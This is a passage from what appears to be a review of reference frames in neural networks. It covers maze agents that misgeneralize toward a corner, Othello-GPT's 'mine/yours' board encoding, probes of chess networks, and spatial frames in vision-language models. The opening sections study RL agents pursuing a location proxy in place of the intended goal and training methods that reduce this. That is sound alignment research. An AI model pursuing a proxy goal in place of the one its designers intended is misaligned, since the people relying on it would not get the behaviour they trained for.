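| Slide a small maze up and to the right within the image | the old spot, now inside the maze | the maze's upper right corner | the maze's upper right corner |
| Extend the maze and start the mouse beyond the old corner | back to the old corner | back to the old corner | further away, to the new corner |

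Each test isolates a different candidate, so identifying the goal requires two of them. The rotation test would also need a landmark, such as a coloured wall, at the trained corner during both training and testing. Without one, a rotated random maze would look like any other random maze, and the network could not tell which corner used to hold the cheese. The sliding test is practical because the game already pads smaller mazes to fill the image. It would work best on an agent trained with the maze always in the same part of the image.

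Langosco and colleagues ran the equivalent of the third test in CoinRun by letting the agent pass through the end wall. In their corner mazes, they moved only the cheese. The rotated mazes in *Localizing goal misgeneralization* tested how the network encodes the way to the cheese, not what attracts the mouse to the corner. The swapped activations tested whether the network encodes the cheese's position in the image. These experiments give good evidence that the network uses a screen-fixed code for the cheese, but they do not show which of the three candidates describes the attraction to the corner.

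### Training that separates the object from its usual place

A designer can weaken a location proxy by sometimes putting the object elsewhere during training. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when levels with the cheese away from the corner are rare. In its version of the corner maze, the cheese was usually at the top left of a 13 × 13 maze, and the mouse started at a random position. The network received the whole maze as three grids of yes-or-no values, one each for walls, mouse and cheese. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agents kept going to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere.

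Ordinary training maximises the average reward. If only 1% of levels have the cheese elsewhere, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead used regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level θ and the reward that the policy π can expect there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

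Suppose the cheese is five steps away and not in the corner. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so the best policy earns 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. A policy that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is 0.996. When the cheese is in the corner, the same policy has zero regret if it takes the shortest route.

Minimax-regret training aims to minimize a policy's largest regret over any mixture of levels. An automated adversary finds levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those more often. If the policy ignores the cheese, the agent will therefore train on more and more levels with the cheese away from the corner.

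Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a guarantee for an ideal version of this method, in which the policy has access to the full state of the level. Any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward on every mixture of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because a policy can pursue the proxy everywhere and still be within ε of the best training score if the share of levels that penalise the proxy is no larger than ε.

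Practical versions fell short of the ideal but helped considerably. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the levels had the cheese outside the corner. The strongest method did so at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%. It could make altered copies of difficult levels, and it calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is rarely possible outside simple tasks. When none of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner, training succeeded only if the adversary could move the cheese.

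An agent can have a good average score and still pursue a location-based proxy goal. The researchers tested single agents on 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese in a different position. Some agents reached the cheese when it was in part of the maze but failed when it was elsewhere. More advanced methods and more varied training levels enlarged the area in which agents succeeded, but they still failed at some cheese positions.

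The random starting positions do not show whether the proxy was a place or a direction. No start can be above or to the left of the top left corner, so an agent that heads for that corner and an agent that goes as far up and left as possible end up on the same square.

### Goals when location is no guide

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ruled out location proxies by putting the goal in a random place every time. Their agents received a 128 × 128 pixel image of the whole 8 × 8 maze and moved in directions fixed relative to the screen. Each agent trained to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, most of which the agents had not seen in training.

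The agents' choices were largely consistent. If each object has a score s, the model gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's object pairs correctly predicted the object it chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did.

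Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a smaller test. They trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. The two studies used different objects and convolutional networks, so the dominant feature probably depends on these details.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. *Localizing goal misgeneralization* guesses that something similar happened in the corner maze, where the agent may have first learned to go to the corner and then to seek the cheese, without completely losing the earlier goal. The 2026 results make this more plausible, but they are indirect evidence because no agent in that study could have learned a location goal. A direct test would train an agent with the cheese in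 the corner, continue with the cheese in random places, and then map the positions where the agent still fails.

Brown and Young built a simple model, with ten internal weights and 57 fitted parameters, to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. The model simulates how each stage of training changes the value of the goal's colour and shape, and how that change spreads to similar features. Crosses have the strongest effect on what the agent seeks later, and black has the weakest. When fitted to all the data, the model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. The model's features are four colours and six shapes, so it would need features for places and directions to predict when a location proxy will form or persist.

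## Othello-GPT: a board encoded from the point of view of the player to move

A network can encode the pieces in a board game by colour (an allocentric frame) or by whether they belong to the player to move (an egocentric frame). Researchers have studied this most closely in Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned Othello from lists of moves.

### The game and the network

In Othello, two players place discs that are black on one side and white on the other on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A player who has no such move passes. A single move can flip discs several squares away, so a list of moves does not directly show which player owns each disc.

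In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to continue lists of Othello moves. Each item in a list names one of the 60 squares that the players can fill. The network has eight layers and passes 512 activations per move from one layer to the next. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and never received the board, the rules or the colour of any disc. Because it makes a prediction after every move, it predicts for Black and White in turn.

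After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made errors in only 0.02% of cases.

### Reading black and white from the activations

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board by fitting a probe for each square that classified it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares in every layer, not much better than their 26.7% error on an untrained network. The error of probes with one hidden layer fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer, but never below 25.4% on the untrained network. In 2022, these results suggested that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

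Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had seven legal moves, for example, they took the network's top seven predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

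The network's moves therefore depend on information about the board. But gradient descent finds a separate adjustment for each position, so it could have worked whether the network encoded discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the player to move.

### From colour to ownership

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes a single unit that suggested the model encodes discs by whose they are rather than by color. On odd-numbered moves, the unit seemed to respond when one particular square was white and another was black. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the reverse. In both cases, the first disc belongs to the opponent and the second to the player to move.

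Nanda then fitted separate linear colour probes to Black's turns and White's turns. Each was nearly perfect on its own turns, and the two were nearly negatives of each other. The probe from Black's turns also worked fairly well on White's turns once he swapped the colours in its answers, though less well in the corners. This systematic reversal of colours is good evidence of a player-relative encoding.

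In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) followed this up on the same network. They relabelled every square as "mine" (owned by the player to move), "yours" (owned by the opponent) or "empty", and fitted one linear probe per layer to both players' turns. Accuracy rose from 90.9% in the first layer they tested to above 99% in the last three, with a peak of 99.6%. Linear probes for colour stayed at about 75% in all but the first layer, and nonlinear colour probes peaked at 98.7%.

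In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same gap in a network they had trained themselves. Their linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy for ownership and at most 75.8% for colour.

### Why no linear probe can compute the colour

As in the earlier board-game example, let m stand for ownership (+1 for the player to move, −1 for the opponent) and c for colour (+1 for black, −1 for white). If t is the turn (+1 for Black, −1 for White), then

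c = m·t

| Player to move | Disc | m | t | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | white | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| White | black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | white | +1 | −1 | −1 |

No threshold on the sum am + bt can separate black from white, because for any weights a and b the sum averages zero over the two black rows and also over the two white rows. Sums of retinal and eye signals cannot produce head-centred receptive fields for the same reason.

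A nonlinear probe can easily compute colour from ownership and turn, because c = |m + t| − 1. Two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value, one outputting m + t when it is positive and the other outputting −(m + t) when m + t is negative. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes of 2022 did something like this, reading ownership and turn from the network and combining them into a colour.

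The algebra seems to leave a puzzle, since a linear colour probe still scores about 75%. Empty squares probably account for most of that. Li and colleagues report that answering "empty" for every square would be wrong 52.95% of the time, so about 47% of squares are empty. If a probe finds all of these and guesses the colour of every disc, its expected accuracy is

0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.735

This breakdown of the probe's answers is calculated rather than measured. The calculation's first assumption is realistic, because Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could tell empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step alone. To reach 75%, the probe would have to classify 53% of the discs correctly. Information about whose turn it is could be enough to do that much better than chance, because the opponent has just captured some discs, so a disc is probably slightly more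 likely to be the opponent's.

A linear rule can get at most three of the four combinations right, which would raise the total to about 87%. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a rule. If the four combinations are equally common, the training loss is lowest when the weights on m and t are both zero, and the probe then predicts colour no better than chance. However, the best linear probe of Li and colleagues scored 79.6%, which implies the right colour for about 61% of discs, so it must have used some information that this estimate leaves out.

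### Editing the board by adding a direction

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used these directions to edit the board. To turn a disc on some square from "yours" into "mine", they added a multiple of that square's "mine" direction to the activations x in every layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the direction and α sets the size of the change. They ran 1,000 test cases and counted errors the same way Li and colleagues had.

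| Change to the board | Errors without intervention | Errors after gradient descent on a nonlinear probe | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove one disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a direction worked at least as well as the more elaborate method.

They could also read from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped. In a player-relative encoding, a flipped disc stays "yours", because it belongs to the opponent of the player to move both before and after the move. The other discs already on the board switch between "mine" and "yours" when the turn passes. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a flipped disc made the network predict moves as if the disc had not flipped, with 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the change.

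Probes can read the board from layers where editing it has no effect. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers did nothing, although probes were nearly as accurate there as in any other layer. In a single-layer network, linear probes could also read the board, but editing it did not steer the predictions. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer behaved much like the full-sized one.

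The network may also have shortcuts for the endgame. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board in a growing number of positions. Few squares are empty by then, and a larger share of them are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in this half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so any shortcut only supplements the board representation.

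### Attention heads that follow one player

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that selects which earlier items to draw on. In the first layer of Othello-GPT, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found two heads that attend only to moves by the player to move and three that attend only to the opponent's moves. In a game without passes, a head that followed Black would attend to the odd-numbered moves throughout. These heads instead switch between odd and even moves at every step, so they distinguish the player to move from the opponent rather than Black from White.

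Hazineh and colleagues classified the attention heads in their eight-layer network. Nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers followed one player or the other. In the last layer, about half attended mainly to the first move or the most recent ones. Heads that follow one player appeared even in a single-layer network.

An attention head can pick out one player's moves without any information about colour. As long as nobody has passed, the moves alternate, so the last move in the list is the opponent's, the one before it was made by the player to move, and so on back to the start.

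Passes could show whether "mine" refers to the player to move or to the player who made every second move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg assigned their labels by odd and even steps, so the two are the same on ordinary turns but differ after a pass. In a later retest, the network's top prediction was legal in 98.67% of cases after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall, even though the input does not mark passes. The network seems to detect most passes, but this is uncertain because late in the game many empty squares are legal for either player. Probing ownership just after a pass would be a more direct test.

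### Relative ownership on a fixed board

Othello-GPT's board representation mixes two reference frames, with ownership encoded relative to the player to move and location fixed to the board. Squares are labelled by their position on the board in the input and output, so A1 is the same corner whoever is to move. The probes likewise use one set of directions for each fixed square. Chess networks can make location relative to the player as well, by turning the board around for one player.

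Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, separated the two parts. Ordinary linear probes need 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. Lee and colleagues instead gave each square s one vector r and each state (empty, current player or opponent) one vector f, shared by all squares. Their probe scores each combination as

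score = rᵀBf

where the matrix B is a linear function of the activations. In a position where the current player owns D3, for example, B should give the vector for D3 a high score when paired with the vector for "current player".

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Two axes were enough to describe a square's state. One separated empty squares from filled ones, and the other separated the current player's discs from the opponent's. The square vectors were arranged roughly by the rows and columns of the board. Replacing the state of one or more squares in B and converting the change back into activations brought the number of errors in the predicted moves close to zero.

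Lee and colleagues call the viewpoint egocentric, which fits the ownership labels but not the squares. Their results show how the representations of ownership and square combine, with one ownership axis that applies to the whole board. Their probes used only player-relative labels, so the results add no new comparison between ownership and colour.

### The October 2026 retest

A probe can also score well by picking up simple facts about the moves. For example, a disc placed on F5 two moves ago probably still belongs to the player who placed it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the original result such facts could explain.

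Garg's baseline is a set of classifiers that receive no activations. Their input is whether anyone has played on a square, which player did so and how many moves ago, with no information about later flips. The test ran the network released by Li and colleagues on 1,000 new random games. The last column of the table gives the share of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy that the linear probe closed.

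| Labels | Baseline without activations | Linear probe | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | −30% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 92% |

The ownership result holds up well because the probe could not score 0.986 without accounting for flipped discs. The baseline records only who placed each disc and ignores flips. The linear colour probe scores 74.5%, which is below this baseline, so its score is no evidence that it reads the board's colours.

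A related test gave linear probes the baseline facts and the activations together. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989 for ownership but left it at 0.77 for colour. Garg's nonlinear colour probe reached 0.892 and closed 45% of the gap. That is less than the 2022 probes would suggest, but Garg's probe was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square.

The 92% depends on the choice of baseline. A summary that roughly estimated the flips would score higher and leave the network less credit.

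In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) retrained seven other language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. With the full set of random games, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The activations of different models also lined up closely after a linear mapping. This suggests that the models learned similar codes, but it doesn't show which reference frame they use, since models that all encoded colour could line up just as well.

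### Units that follow short rules

Later work traced the player-relative code to individual neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Lin and others had found in 2024. When someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, this neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This fits the relative frame, because the player who has just moved is now the opponent.

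Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the unit's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. The questions could cover whether a square was mine, yours or empty, which move came last, and which discs that move flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units.

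In a typical rule, one square is empty, the next along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds a disc belonging to the player to move. This pattern makes the empty square a legal move. A rule written in terms of disc colour would need separate versions for Black's and White's turns.

To test whether these units affect the model's predictions, Singh and colleagues switched off those that responded to one pattern. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, a move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern but far from complete, so other units must contribute to the same predictions.

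The trees' good fit is weaker evidence about the frame because they were never given colours instead of relative labels. Fitting the same trees to the colours and the player to move would show how much the relative labels simplify the rules.

The network's activations also contain information about the other player's options. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, divided illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap no discs, and those that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn. Moves in the third group become legal when every "mine" and "yours" on the board is swapped. Linear probes could distinguish the three groups.

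### Whether the relative label is only easier to read

One objection is that the relative labels may suit linear probes better, whatever the network uses. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg raise a version of this themselves. If a unit's activation were the square of the distance between two objects, it would be a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance. A researcher's sense that one of these quantities is more natural is weak evidence about the network.

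Unlike in that example, neither ownership nor colour is simpler than the other, since c = m·t also means that m = c·t. If the activations held colour and turn, linear probes would succeed for colour and fail for ownership, the opposite of what happened. Garg's baselines were also almost equal for the two sets of labels, so ownership is not much easier to predict from the moves. The difference in probe accuracy therefore reflects how this network arranges its information.

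Testing whether the network uses this encoding requires adding the same direction on both players' turns, because making a disc "mine" on Black's turn also makes it black. On White's turn, a direction that means "mine" should make the disc white. If the direction meant "black" instead, the edit would fail on White's turns and leave about 2.7 errors in each of those positions, or about 1.4 per position overall if the 1,000 test cases were split evenly between the players. The measured average was 0.10, so the later layers use the direction as information about ownership.

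The interventions do not rule out that the network also encodes colour in a nonlinear form. Colour would be of little use, though, because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move. This could be tested by reversing the network's turn signal while leaving ownership unchanged. The network would then predict the other player's moves if it worked from colour and turn, but its predictions would stay the same if it worked from ownership.

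All the evidence for this relative code comes from networks trained on random games. Probes recovered the board less accurately from the version that Li and colleagues trained on about 140,000 championship games, and even nonlinear probes had error rates of at least 9.4%. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others in which such a network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Such a network may depend partly on the sequence of moves, and its code for ownership could be less consistent.

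## Chess networks: a relative frame built into the input or learned from move text

Othello-GPT had to learn which discs belonged to the player to move. Some chess networks receive the equivalent information in their input, which describes every position from that player's side. Others receive only the text of games, in which "e4" names the same square for both players, so they would have to learn any code relative to the player to move.

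### The board that Leela Chess Zero receives

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network's input consists mainly of 12 grids of 8 × 8 zeros and ones, one for each of the six piece types on each side. For example, one grid marks the pawns of the player to move, and another marks the opponent's pawns. The engine also turns the board so that the player's own side always occupies the same rows.

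The table shows the network's input for the same position with White to move and with Black to move. When Black is to move, a piece on rank r appears on rank 9 − r.

| Piece on the board | Input when White is to move | Input when Black is to move |
|---|---|---|
| White king, rank 1 | player's king, rank 1 | opponent's king, rank 8 |
| White pawn, rank 5 | player's pawn, rank 5 | opponent's pawn, rank 4 |
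| Black king, rank 8 | opponent's king, rank 8 | player's king, rank 1 |
| Black pawn, rank 2 | opponent's pawn, rank 2 | player's pawn, rank 7 |

On Black's turn, a black pawn one step from promotion appears on rank 7 in the input, just as a white pawn would on White's turn. The network's output also uses the turned board. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) notes that promotion is possible only on rank 8, whichever side is playing.

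Leela represents both the ownership and the location of pieces relative to the player to move, whereas Othello-GPT keeps its squares fixed to the board. Leela can therefore use the same rule for promoting pawns for both players, and Jenner and colleagues point out that it doesn't need to learn the symmetry between White and Black.

The input still contains some information about colour. The full version has 112 grids, of which 104 describe the last eight boards. The other eight are uniform grids for facts such as castling rights and the colour of the player to move. All eight boards show the pieces from the current player's side, so a white pawn keeps the same label, "mine" or "theirs", across them.

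AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela is modelled, builds the frame into its input in much the same way. The current player's and the opponent's pieces have separate grids, the board is turned towards the current player, and a grid filled with a single value indicates that player's colour. AlphaZero's network is convolutional, while the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer that treats the 64 squares like the words of a text.

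### What a probe of Leela can show

Leela's input already labels pieces as "mine" or "theirs", so a probe that read "my rook on this square" from its activations would not be evidence of a learned frame. Even an untrained copy would probably preserve much of this information. A linear probe for white and black would be more informative. Colour is the product of ownership and turn, so a network that represented it linearly would have had to compute it. A failed probe, however, would show only that the network had kept the frame its designers chose.

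Probes can still show what the network computes within that frame. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a single best line of play and trained a probe to predict the square where the player's second move would land. The probe was right 92% of the time, versus 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Jenner's probe compared the activations of different squares, so its prediction was a square on the turned board.

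Leela's input format does not determine which frame the network uses when it looks ahead to the opponent's reply. If Leela received the position before that reply as a new input, every piece would change owner and the board would turn around. The network might use the opponent's frame for the reply, or it might keep the whole line of play in the frame of the player who is to move now. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about the opponent's replies in the activations, but did not compare these two possibilities.

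### A chess model trained on the text of games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended the study of learned frames from Othello to chess by training transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from Lichess. The networks read text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character. The letter N stands for a knight of either colour, so a network has to infer each piece's colour from the order of the moves. After training, 99.8% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal.

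For each square, Karvonen fitted a linear probe that chose between 13 labels: empty, or one of six types of piece on either side. On new games, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes on the same network with random weights. The second figure is inflated because at least half the squares are always empty and many pieces stay where they started. The difference is clearer in the F1 score, which penalises both missed pieces and false alarms. F1 scores for the pieces were 0.98 or higher in the trained network and between 0.47 and 0.67 in the random one.

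Karvonen then tested whether the network uses this information. He picked a piece the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the game text unchanged. He sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they would be legal with the piece gone.

| Network | Legal on the altered board, no intervention | Legal on the altered board, with intervention |
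|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% |

Without the intervention, most moves were illegal on the altered board because the network usually output a move for the missing piece. The large improvement is good evidence that the network's moves depend on the board information the probes find. In the example with the c2 pawn, however, the edit also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

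### Why the 99.6% does not identify the frame

Karvonen describes the labels as "mine" and "yours", following Nanda and colleagues. But he fitted one group of probes on White's moves and another on Black's. Within each group, mine/yours and white/black labels refer to the same pieces, so the probes' accuracy would be the same in either frame.

The piece-removal experiment has the same limitation. Each edit removed a piece of the player to move, using a direction fitted on that player's own turns. The edit would work equally well whether the direction meant "my pawn on c2" or "white pawn on c2".

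*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024), a blog post that preceded the paper, reports fitting a single linear probe for white and black to both players' moves. The probe reached 86% accuracy, compared with 98.0–99.2% for probes fitted to each player's moves separately. A network with a relative code should produce a drop like this, and Karvonen concluded that the network uses a "my / their" board. He guessed that it learns one procedure for choosing a move and reuses it for both players.

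It is hard to tell how much colour information the 86% reflects. Suppose a probe identifies every empty square and every type of piece but guesses the colours at random. With n pieces on the board, its expected accuracy is

1 − n/128

which is 75% with all 32 pieces and 84% with 20. A piece's location gives further clues, since a pawn on rank 2 is nearly always white. The probe could therefore have reached 86% with little help from any linear code for colour.

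The drop could also come from where the probes read the activations. The separate probes read them at the full stop before White's moves and at the space before Black's. A network may process these two characters differently, which could make it harder to fit any single probe to both players' moves. A mine/yours probe fitted to both would have shown whether the difficulty was specific to colour, but Karvonen does not report one.

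Later papers did not resolve this. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) cites earlier work for the claim that linear probes of chess models succeeded only with mine/yours labels. But the measurements it describes come from the full stops in the move text, where White is always to move, so mine/yours and White/Black labels could not have given different results.

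Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) took the opposite view in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, arguing that relative labels suit chess less well than Othello because White and Black follow very different strategies. But they too fitted separate probes for White's and Black's moves, so their best accuracy of 95% is equally compatible with both frames. They also edited the network's activations to remove pieces from the board it represents. On average, the edited network gave 88.8% of its probability to moves legal on the altered board, compared with 41.0% without an edit.

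### A colour probe that works on both players' moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) report the clearest departure from the Othello pattern in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess transformers on random games, human games or games between chess engines, with each move written as two squares, such as "e2e4". For half of the models, they trained a colour probe together with the network, which encourages the network to make colour readable. For the other half, they fitted the probe only after training the network, which makes these models more informative.

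In that second half, a single linear probe for white and black, fitted to both players' moves, classified 82–97% of squares correctly. Empty squares inflate this figure, so Balogh and Jelasity also measured accuracy on only the squares that held a piece or that the probe predicted held one. This accuracy ranged from 56% to 93% and was highest in a network trained on 16 million human games.

If a network encoded only ownership and turn, a linear probe could get the colour right for at most 75% of pieces, assuming the four combinations were equally common. The limit is higher in real games because most pieces near White's edge of the board are white. Position should be a weaker guide to colour in random games, where pieces move around the board more, yet the probe scored 88% on piece squares in a network trained on 10 million random games. Some of these networks therefore probably represent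 colour in a roughly linear form. A baseline that used only the list of moves, like Garg's for Othello, would make this more certain.

Balogh and Jelasity did not fit a mine/yours probe to the same networks, and a network can encode both colour and ownership, so their result doesn't show that these networks encode colour more strongly than ownership. Their study also differs from Karvonen's in the notation and the layer they probed, and either difference could explain why their best colour probes did better.

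They also found little evidence that the networks use the board state that the probe decodes. In one test, an automated opponent chose legal moves that made the probe as inaccurate as possible. One network trained on 10 million random games made an error in 54% of games against this opponent, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random and 97% against one that directly searched for moves likely to provoke an error.

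This is weaker evidence about the rest of the network, because the probe read only the last layer. In the Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues, edits to the board representation worked in the middle layers but not in the last two. The chess networks may likewise use a board representation in earlier layers, and its frame could differ from the one in the last layer.

### Pawns and checkers pieces

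Labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" on a fixed board is less useful in chess than in Othello. In Othello, these labels make the rule for trapping discs the same for both players. In chess, a white pawn on e4 captures on d5 or f5, while a black pawn on e4 captures on d3 or f3. The network therefore can't determine the moves of "my pawn on e4" without also representing which colour is to move, unless the board is flipped to match the player, as in Leela's input.

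A network trained on game text could learn to represent some pieces by owner and others by colour. Knights, bishops, rooks and queens move the same way for both players, so representing them by owner would work well. Colour might be more convenient for pawns, which move in opposite directions for White and Black. Accuracy averaged over all pieces could hide this difference, so researchers should compare the two sets of labels for each type of piece.

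Ordinary pieces in checkers also move only forwards. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained transformers on the text of checkers games and probed them with mine/yours labels. The best probe classified 87% of the 32 playable squares correctly, compared with about 76% for networks with random weights. Joshi and colleagues did not try black/white labels or interventions, so the result is consistent with a relative code but does not favour it over one based on colour. The network with the best probe score was trained on random games and produced few legal moves, so a network may not be able to use a board state that a probe can read from it.

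### The experiment that would separate the frames

A decisive test would be to fit a probe on White's turns and apply it unchanged to Black's turns. On White's turns, a direction for a white pawn on e4 could have any of the three meanings in the table, but under each meaning it would respond differently on Black's turns.

| What the network encodes | What the same direction detects on Black's turns |
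|---|---|
| Colour, on a fixed board | a white pawn on e4 |
| Ownership, on a fixed board | a black pawn on e4 |
| Ownership, on a board with its ranks reversed | a black pawn on e5 |

Rejecting the colour code would require the probe to respond systematically to one of the other two pawns, not just to be less accurate on Black's turns. Researchers could then fit one probe for each set of labels, using both players' moves in the same network, as Hazineh and colleagues did for Othello.

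An intervention would test which code the network uses. On Black's turns, a researcher would subtract the direction fitted on White's turns, both in positions with a white pawn on e4 and in positions with black pawns on e4 and e5. If the direction encodes colour, the network should choose moves as if the white pawn were gone, and the edit should have little effect in the positions with two black pawns. If it encodes ownership, the network should choose moves as if one of the two black pawns were gone. The missing pawn would be the one on e4 if the network represents a fixed board, and the one on e5 if it represents a reversed board.

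Karvonen, Davis and colleagues, and Balogh and Jelasity do not report this comparison, but all have released their models and code, so other researchers could run it without training a new chess network.

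## Reference frames in language and vision-language models

A language model takes in text and produces text, and a vision-language model also takes in images. Neither has a body or a heading, so in work on vision-language models "egocentric" means relative to the camera that took the picture.

### Two meanings of "allocentric"

Suppose a man faces the camera with a bag beside him. The bag is left of him in the picture, but it is on his right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, use this example and call the description from the man's viewpoint "allocentric", as much of this literature does. The viewpoint can also belong to an animal, or to a chair or sofa with a clear front. But the man's frame turns when he turns, so it is his egocentric frame and is not fixed to the world. "Person-centred" is a clearer name for it.

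The table shows where the bag is relative to the man, for a camera that at first looks north.

| Situation | Camera's frame | Man's frame | World frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man faces the camera | left | right | west |
| He turns his back to the camera | left | left | west |
| He faces as at first, and the camera moves round behind him | right | right | west |

The descriptions from the camera's and the man's viewpoints differ only in the first row, so pictures of people seen from behind cannot show which frame a model uses. To convert one description into the other, the model needs the man's position and the direction he faces, just as an agent needs its own position and heading.

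Other researchers keep the world-fixed meaning of "allocentric". *Theory of Space* (2026) asks models to write an "allocentric map" whose origin is their starting position and whose north is the direction they first faced. It asks separately for egocentric relations such as "front, near".

### Questions that leave the frame open

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) introduced COMFORT, a test of ambiguity between reference frames. Each series has 36 images that follow an object along a circular path. One set uses balls, which have no front, and another uses a car, whose front provides a second reference frame. The test leaves out world directions such as north because they cause little ambiguity. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (Leonard and Murray, 2026) lists the 2024 paper among the studies in which models defaulted to the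 camera's viewpoint.

In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that don't name a reference frame, such as "Where is the plant?", and counted how often the answers didn't name one either. Qwen2.5-VL named no frame in 94.6% of its answers. GPT-4o and three other models, all from 2024 or early 2025, named none in at least 99%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 405 questions, which would mean that GPT-4o named a frame three times. This measure doesn't show which frame the models use.

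The team then trained models to describe each scene in both frames. GPT-4o drafted the first example answers, software corrected the positions in the image, and people corrected the directions objects faced. The training set grew to about 4,000 examples. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how closely each answer on 1,000 test examples matched the correct one.

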